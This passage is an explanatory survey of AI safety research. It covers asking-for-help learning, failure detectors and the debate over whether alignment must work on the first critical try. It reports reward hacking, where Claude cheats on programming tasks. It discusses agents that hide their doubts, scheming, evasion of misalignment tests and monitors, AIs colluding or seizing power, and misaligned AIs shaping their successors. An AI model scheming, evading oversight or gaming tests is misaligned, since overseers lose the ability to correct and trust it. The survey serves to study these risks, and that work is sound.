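Here ε_N is the lowest error rate a single network can achieve on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε_N is also 1% and a wrong action adds cost only at the step where it is taken, u is 1 and the middle term is 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs five costly steps to recover, the term is about 5. ε_N may be higher than ε, because the collected states are more varied than those the expert visits.

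DAgger is a form of edge learning because the network's errors take it just beyond the states it knows, and the expert then supplies the answers there. It did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But if nobody can recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain copying. The network also has to reach bad states before the expert can correct it, which is harmless in a racing game but unacceptable in surgery. Letting the expert control some of the steps in early rounds makes errors rarer but does not rule them out.

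### Asking before acting

An agent that can learn only by trying actions has no safe way to begin, because any untried action might be excellent or disastrous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore gives the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks what the mentor would do.

Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. A risk of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the total risk has to be low, not just the average. The agent never observes μ, just as a driver who arrives safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was.

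The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if they also apply to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a constant. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would hold only with a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart.

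The agent then decides when to ask as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the two situations are close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, follows the answer and remembers it.

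Suppose the learning algorithm proposes leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone. The agent goes ahead if the doctor once told it to leave a 3 mm spot alone. If the doctor has only ever left 1 mm spots alone, or decided to remove the 3 mm one, the agent asks the doctor what to do. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

The proof bounds both how often the learning algorithm disagrees with the mentor and how much risk each disagreement adds. That risk is at most L times the distance threshold, because the agent acts on its own only when it has a close precedent. If the threshold shrinks as T grows, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

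An agent that achieves nothing can easily avoid catastrophe, so a follow-up also considers reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor would each collect from the same starting point, if each lived with the consequences of their own actions. Much of the earlier theory compares an agent only with what it could still have achieved from wherever it ended up, so an agent can count as successful even after it has caused a catastrophe. Under the stricter comparison, the same method still brings the agent's average reward up to the mentor's, while the rate of asking for help falls to zero.

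The share of steps on which the agent asks for help can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on this share over T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, the limit over a million steps is about 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. The agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, so an initial set of examples could help a great deal. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect OOD detector that nobody has yet.

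### What breaks without the assumptions

If local generalisation fails, a single wrong action can be fatal no matter how closely the situation resembles an earlier one. The agent then has to match the mentor every time, and Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks for help cannot do this, even when the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

The mentor's rule must also be simple enough to learn from examples. For example, situations might lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.005%, but which one is safe varies without any pattern. Local generalisation holds because no wrong action is very risky, yet an answer about one section provides no information about the rest. The mentor would always avoid catastrophe, but an agent that meets a million such situations and asks about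 only 100 of the sections has about four chances in a million of doing so.

Real situations are probably more regular than this. The measure of distance is a more practical worry, because two situations can look alike to an agent but differ in the one respect that matters.

### Agents that ask too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to go right instead of going for the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent handed control to the mentor whenever a measure of its own uncertainty passed a threshold. Over 1,000 levels, asking for help improved the first agent's results with every uncertainty measure tested, even when it asked very rarely.

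However, when the agent used measures of its confidence in its next action to decide when to ask for help, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked better than these measures, probably because some requests came early enough. It also worked about as well as an anomaly detector that compared the agent's internal signals with those from training.

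To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained some directly on the test levels, which would not be possible in real use. A rule given the game's images triggered requests for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A rule given only the agent's internal signals triggered requests less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and relied on ledges instead of the coin. The agent had never needed to detect the coin, and its internal signals apparently did not represent it at all, so no detector that relies on those signals could find the misplaced coin.

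Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises later tests on CoinRun and a maze game, in which a simple rule did better than sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors. The agent asked for help if it had worked on a level for a while without solving it. This rule suits games where a mistake only wastes time, but it would not stop an agent from doing something irreversible in its first few moves.

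Robots need both kinds of trigger. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one detector that must react quickly to erratic movements, because the robot may knock something over, and another that must monitor the robot for longer to detect a lack of progress. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a run of unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next action, so one odd camera image is not enough to raise an alarm. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that detector scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, which can make a detector seem better than it is. A fair test therefore has to compare faulty and normal episodes at the same point in the episode.

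Language-model agents show the same delay. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. They used AUROC to measure how well low confidence identified failures. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and confidence at the last step scored 0.85, but halfway through a task no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60.

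The agents often changed direction, which helps explain why their early doubts predicted so little. On one set of tasks, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, so confidence halfway through often concerned an approach that the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again. This is sensible for research, but it comes too late if the agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending money.

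Some agents fail without expressing any doubt, even at the end. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer-service agents that stopped before finishing and still gave a fluent reply. Counting steps detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.72, though it worked better for an airline (0.77) than for a shop (0.59). Another language model asked to judge the runs did no better than chance.

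The best single detector measured how far the agent's internal signals at each step lay from the average of known successful runs, in standard deviations. It scored each run by its most unusual step and reached 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures where no tool returned an error. Internal signals were informative here but had been no use for finding the coin, so their value depends on what an agent has learned to represent.

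### Stopping instead of asking

An agent without a mentor may still have a fallback that is always safe, such as doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) shows that such an agent can still reach optimal performance in the long run, although the proof requires stronger assumptions than when a mentor is available.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents stop when they should. They gave 12 models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Each request was well meant but left out something important. In one, the user wanted to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent that wasn't given the option to quit assumed the first address was right and sent all the Bitcoin there.

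Permission to quit had little effect by itself, raising safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the Bitcoin task, the agent noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. A longer instruction told agents that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or needed more information to act safely, unless they could first get it by safe means. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness, on the same scale, by only 0.03. The effect varied a lot between models, all of which newer ones have since replaced:

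| Model | Safety without and with the instruction | Helpfulness without and with it | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Part of the safety gain follows from the scoring, because an agent that quits takes no further risky actions. The small loss of helpfulness is more informative, but it would probably be larger in ordinary use. Every task was ambiguous, and the simulator was set to make failure likely, so most agents were not very helpful even when they went ahead. On clear and harmless requests, quitting would usually make the agent less helpful without making it safer. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example halfway through an operation or in the fast lane of a motorway.

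### Broadening the training set in advance

Developers can also widen the training data so that an agent meets fewer unfamiliar situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks with three to five prongs. A six-pronged fork falls outside the training examples in one way, while a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table falls outside them in several. Training in good conduct may have similar limits, since a model trained to be helpful and harmless in small tasks has had no direct training on whether to resist human control.

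The post proposes training on such decisions explicitly. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises it could influence people to run the world in ways nearly everyone would prefer. Developers would vary the details and keep these cases to a small proportion of the training data to limit the cost.

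Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun that a little variety in the training levels can help a lot, but the choice of levels matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training an agent on mazes, only some of which distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Methods that selected mazes for the agent increased the share of distinguishing mazes and sometimes corrected its goal, whereas random selection gave poor results throughout.

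Broad training falls short as a substitute for caution because someone has to anticipate the important situations, and new ones keep arising. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop has no evidence about whether it is acceptable to break a vase placed there. Plaut argues that nobody can remove this kind of uncertainty in advance, so the agent has to detect it and act carefully.

The other weakness concerns models that reason about their own goals. Suppose that most of a model's training rewards it for seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to lying to the model, which might later notice that the conclusion doesn't fit the rest of its training. The added cases are more likely to help if they agree with what the model learns elsewhere in training.

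Broad training works well with asking for help. It reduces how often an agent needs to ask, and the agent's questions show which cases to add to the training data next. DAgger similarly adds training cases from an expert's corrections, but the expert has to find the mistakes instead of waiting for the agent to ask.

### The costs of caution

Asking for help can make an agent only about as safe as its mentor. If each of a mentor's decisions carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 decisions is 37%, even for an agent that matches the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI where no reliably safe mentor exists. A mentor can also be too slow in urgent situations, such as when a car is about to hit something, so the agent needs a safe way to behave until the answer arrives. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022),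 in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they could not get out of, such as after pushing an object off a table, and to call for help if they ended up in one. This reduced the number of times a person had to step in.

Too many requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose that 1% of an agent's 10,000 tasks will fail, and that a detector catches 40% of the failures while also flagging 10% of the good runs. The detector raises 1,030 alarms, of which 40 are real. People who check so many false alarms are likely to become careless. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that detectors like theirs should be used to prioritise runs for human review, not to replace it.

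All these methods also rely on the agent to show its doubt. The CoinRun agent had no doubt to show, because running past the coin was correct by the goal it had learned. A more capable agent might recognise that its goals differ from its mentor's and avoid asking for help, because the answer would stop it from doing what it wants. Plaut therefore proposes building in caution during training, so that the agent stays unsure what its goal is and has a reason to ask. The proposal is not designed to catch an agent that already hides its doubts.

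## Whether small steps remove the need to be right the first time

Asking for help and the other forms of step-by-step learning assume that people can correct an AI after it makes a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people could not do this with a sufficiently powerful AI, and that its alignment would have to hold in a situation nobody could have tested. Gradualists reply that developers can reach powerful AI through many small steps, checking the result of each one before taking the next.

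### The argument for an untested leap

*AGI Ruin*, from 2022, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some future AI will be able to kill everyone, or to make itself able to. If that AI is misaligned, nobody survives to learn from the mistake.
2. Developers therefore can't align it by letting it act, seeing whether it kills or deceives them, and training it on the result. They have to do the training at a level of ability where failure is harmless.
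3. Building only weak AI is no way out. Other developers will eventually build stronger systems, and an AI able to prevent this would itself be dangerous if misaligned.
4. Dangerous conditions differ from safe ones in ways that affect conduct. A more capable AI has more options, and some problems may appear only once it can really defeat its developers.
5. Inspecting the AI's plans can't replace the missing test. People can't foresee all the consequences of a plan made by something more intelligent than they are, and the AI can choose what to show them.
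6. Alignment therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones at the first critical try, the first occasion on which a failure would be irreversible.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from experiments on weaker systems, and expects that people would solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with him that alignment must work on the first critical try, but accuses him of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier failures, which Christiano rejects. Commenters on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* disagreed about whether this accusation was fair. Yudkowsky's argument requires only the weaker claim that developers can't learn enough from earlier failures.

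Yudkowsky uses the example of AI deception to explain why small steps might not remove the need to be right the first time. Suppose that half of the other problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) appear before an AI can hide its misalignment, and half after. Developers would then first meet the later half in systems that may already be deceiving them. They could try to provoke these problems earlier in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that also work outside the laboratory.

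Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call this the gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Adler, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary dangerous experiments, where the experimenter may die but colleagues can carry on.

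The book's online supplement compares testing an AI to testing Bob, a co-worker who might become dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would show little, because the townspeople could still overpower him. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it really had the chance to take over, to see what it did. But they would need a theory of how its mind works to know whether the imitation was good enough, and only a real opportunity would test that theory. The AI's mind might also change as it became more capable or built successors.

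Engineers sometimes succeed with machines they can't reach, but a means of correcting such a machine also has to work the first time, in conditions its designers couldn't reproduce. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opens with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Engineers could still send it new software from Earth, but in 1982 an update meant to improve battery charging accidentally overwrote the data that pointed the antenna, and NASA lost contact for good.

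### Trusting an AI with a year of research

Gradualists argue that nobody has to align a system much more capable than the ones already checked. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed, doing 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. AIs at this level might begin by building a slightly more capable successor. At first, their problem would be much like the one human developers had just faced.

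This chain has to start with a trustworthy AI, and a 2025 exchange about the book concerned what that would take. The gradualist side proposed an AI that people could trust with year-long research tasks. Developers would train it to follow instructions on such tasks and then give it similar ones. Another year of research would not take the AI far outside its training distribution, as suddenly being able to rule the world would. As the work became harder for people to check, AIs would do more of the checking, so no system would have to be far ahead of its overseers.

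Sceptics replied that this assumes the hardest part is already solved. In 2025, Claude still cheated on programming tasks that would take a person an hour. Developers can automatically detect some cheating, such as changes to the tests, but they have no comparable way to check whether a proposed change to an AI would make it more obedient or better at evading oversight. An AI able to do a year of original research would probably also reason well enough to ask why it should follow instructions. Gradualists agreed that such an AI might scheme, meaning pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims, but saw no reason to be confident that it would.

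Another objection is that a small increase in ability may require a large advance in alignment. If alignment consists of handling thousands of special cases correctly, experience with one kind of case may not help with the next. For example, stopping a model from inventing facts does little to stop it from flattering users. A system that learned to prevent chatbots from offending people may be a poor judge of whether a new drug is harmful. OpenAI's experiments with beneficial traits give some support to both sides, since good conduct spread to other subjects, but unevenly.

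Small losses could also accumulate over the chain, as they did in self-training. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 steps. This assumes nobody notices when a step fails. If overseers catch nine failures in ten and repeat the step, with the same odds each time, the chance rises to about 90%. Making the steps smaller helps little if overseers can't tell when one has gone wrong.

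Undetected failures would be especially serious if AIs design their own successors. A misaligned AI that couldn't take over could still align the next system with its own goals instead of its developers' and leave the takeover to that system. Later systems would then inherit the misaligned goals through the process meant to preserve alignment.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks developers would notice the danger. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025) and the discussion below it, he answers the analogy with a series of Bobs. The first would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and others might become the real mayor of a town and then the governor of a province. The danger would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak accepts that AI could end in catastrophe,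 but he expects visible failures of growing size first, so that if people fail, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

### Which try is critical

A critical try isn't necessarily a worrying one. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since a drinker who is wrong about poison can't learn from the mistake, but poison is very unlikely. People also succeed at difficult things the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. The dispute is therefore about how likely failure is and how much practice in safer conditions can teach.

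Carlsmith defines a first critical try in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until AIs have this advantage, people are safe even if AIs want to take over. Afterwards, safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four forms:

| Form of advantage | What AIs could do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
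| Coordinated | Several AIs could take over by working together, and are able to coordinate | Restrict communication between AIs, and rely less on AIs to restrain each other |
| Correlated, short-term | Several AIs could disempower people by seeking power at around the same time, without any agreement | Harder, because restricting communication isn't enough |
| Correlated, long-term | The same, but over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

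The gradualist plan helps most against a single AI gaining an advantage over the others. If each new AI is only slightly more capable than the existing ones, they may be able to stop it. But people would then depend on those AIs, and the whole group might be able to take over together. Carlsmith thinks that some group of AIs will probably reach this position if development continues without slowing. *AGI Ruin* argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs could make a deal even if their goals differed. For example, one AI might approve another's dangerous design in return for a share of what it gained.

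AIs that work separately could still fail together. A war or natural disaster could simultaneously give many of them a better chance of gaining power, and one AI's visible attempt could encourage others to join.

There may be no single critical try. Carlsmith notes that an attempted takeover has some probability of success, so there could be a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. A commenter on his essay adds that neither people nor the AI would know for certain when the critical moment had come. A misaligned AI might be able to win but wrongly believe that it couldn't, and do nothing. People would then survive the first critical try without having solved the problem, and might take their survival as evidence that their methods worked.

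Spreading the danger over several systems weakens the image of a single leap more than it weakens the argument that people need to be right the first time. People get more chances to notice a problem, but there are also more times when a failure could be final.

### Catching misalignment and trying again

One response is to accept that some uncertainty will remain and make each step as small as possible. According to a 2026 argument, every technical plan for aligning superintelligence, whether theoretical or experimental, has to rely on evidence from a world without superintelligence. Developers can still improve their chances by testing whether their theories correctly predict how new models behave, and by continuously measuring AI's effects. They can also reduce how far they have to extrapolate by making each model only slightly more capable than the last, strengthening society's defences,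 and waiting between steps until they understand why the current model is aligned. Competition between companies and countries makes waiting difficult and, according to the same argument, is probably the most important obstacle.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay that gives its author's own views, describes how a developer could iterate on a single model. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Here the barriers are methods of detecting misalignment:

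1. Fine-tune a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. During this process, examine it with many largely independent methods, including hostile prompts and tools that interpret its internal signals.
3. If there are signs of misalignment, find the approximate cause.
4. Return to an earlier point in training, change the method and try again.
5. When no warning signs remain, release the model gradually and continue to monitor it. If new signs appear, go back to step 3.

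If the same failure keeps returning, the developer should change plans. Using an early version of this loop, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on programming tasks. It changed the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

The proposal depends on two predictions, that the warning signs will disappear after a fairly small number of attempts and that a model without warning signs will really be aligned. Repeated attempts make the second less likely to hold, because each one is another chance to produce a misaligned model that passes the tests.

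Suppose a developer has six independent tests, each of which misses half of all misaligned models, so that together they miss 1 in 64. Suppose also that aligned models always pass, and that every attempt produces a new model with the same chance of being misaligned. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If 49 in 50 attempts do, the chance is 43%. A long run of failures before the first pass suggests that most attempts produce misaligned models, which is a reason to distrust the model that passed.

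The tests would also have to fail independently, but a model that deliberately hides from one may be able to hide from several. The essay argues that a model no more capable than a human expert would find it very hard to evade half a dozen good methods at once. It would have to recognise real opportunities among many artificial ones, and keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its readable internal signals. The essay recommends checking this by having researchers build deliberately misaligned models that try to get past all the tests. If the researchers can't build one that succeeds, this is only weak evidence of safety, because they can't try every way a model could be misaligned.

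The essay predicts that its assumptions will start to fail once AIs reason much better than people do. The hope is that human-level AIs will be doing much of the safety research by then. The bumpers are therefore a way to get the trustworthy first AI in the gradualists' chain, but they don't settle whether the later AIs would be trustworthy too.

### What would change each side's mind

Both sides can accept that AI's abilities will grow continuously, but they disagree about whether its conduct will also change gradually. Yudkowsky replies to Barak that continuous growth doesn't remove the need to generalise from conditions where people can observe their failures to conditions where failure kills them.

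Another participant in that discussion gives an example in which small steps don't remove the need to be right the first time. An AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts only when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days, then tries to take over. Its developers could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18. They would learn what it intended, but they would run an 18% risk of losing and would still need a correction that works on later days. Barak doubts that a misaligned AI would care about nothing except taking over. He adds that if many copies made the same calculation, some would probably get caught.

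Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), says the book neglects how much the world may change before superintelligence arrives. By then, researchers may have had years of experience with powerful AIs and their failures. He agrees that building superintelligence with current methods in today's world would probably end very badly, but thinks there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk along the way. A critic in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) similarly finds the book's case plausible but not certain, even without a radical discontinuity.

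Gradualists should become less confident if a safeguard works for several generations of models and then fails after a modest gain in ability. Pessimists should become less confident if developers repeatedly predict, before training each model, how often it will misbehave, and the predictions stay accurate when models gain important new abilities.

Even a gradual change in conduct helps only if people see it before the damage is irreversible. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* told Barak that he would change his mind on this point if he expected repeated cases in which an AI schemed against its developer, gained control of a data centre or the trust of the developer's leaders, and then got caught. In his view, people would then have several chances to learn how to control AIs at that level, but he expects progress to be too fast for such cases. This makes the evidence hard to interpret,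 because a pessimist may find a series of serious but contained failures more reassuring than none at all.

Another reply to Barak explains how there could be none. AIs might be able to hide their aims reliably above some level of ability, but be able to take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study schemers only below the first level, and these may differ from the ones that matter. A gradualist should take this possibility much more seriously if a new method of examining old models showed that one had hidden serious aims through years of use.

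Developers also learn little from failures if they treat only the symptoms. Under commercial pressure, a developer may patch a model to make a problem rarer, release it, and move on to a more capable model in which the remaining problem is harder to detect. Pessimists think this is already happening. They would have reason to reconsider if developers removed the cause of a failure and the failure did not return in later models, even in tests unlike those that first revealed it.

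The value of the evidence from all such tests depends on whether an AI behaves the same when it thinks nobody is watching. A review of *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* argues that leading models probably know when they are being tested, and may not attempt an escape unless they believe it could succeed. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), whose author has spent six months building alignment tests, disputes the first point, suggesting that people mistake some of the models' odd behaviour for consistent awareness of being tested.

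Researchers could investigate this by changing whether a model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. If the model behaved the same way in both cases, and in ordinary use, pessimists should trust the other tests more. *Putting up Bumpers* describes a result that should worry gradualists, in which a model responds to facts about its situation that researchers can't fake, such as evidence of the date. But a model that believes nobody is watching may still know that it couldn't win, so its good behaviour in private is weaker evidence about the critical try than it might seem.

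People still disagree about whether checking can keep pace with ability, and the answer may depend on how we measure ability. The length of the tasks AIs can complete has grown exponentially, so each new model adds more hours than the last. Progress in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, has been closer to linear. Neither metric directly measures how well one generation of AI can supervise the next.

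A more direct test would be to have each new model hide serious flaws in realistic research, then measure what share of the flaws people and the previous model could find together. If that share stayed high over several generations, including models that did better research than people, pessimists would have good reason to take the gradualist plan more seriously. If it fell steadily, gradualists would have to expect one of their small steps to eventually fail without anyone noticing.
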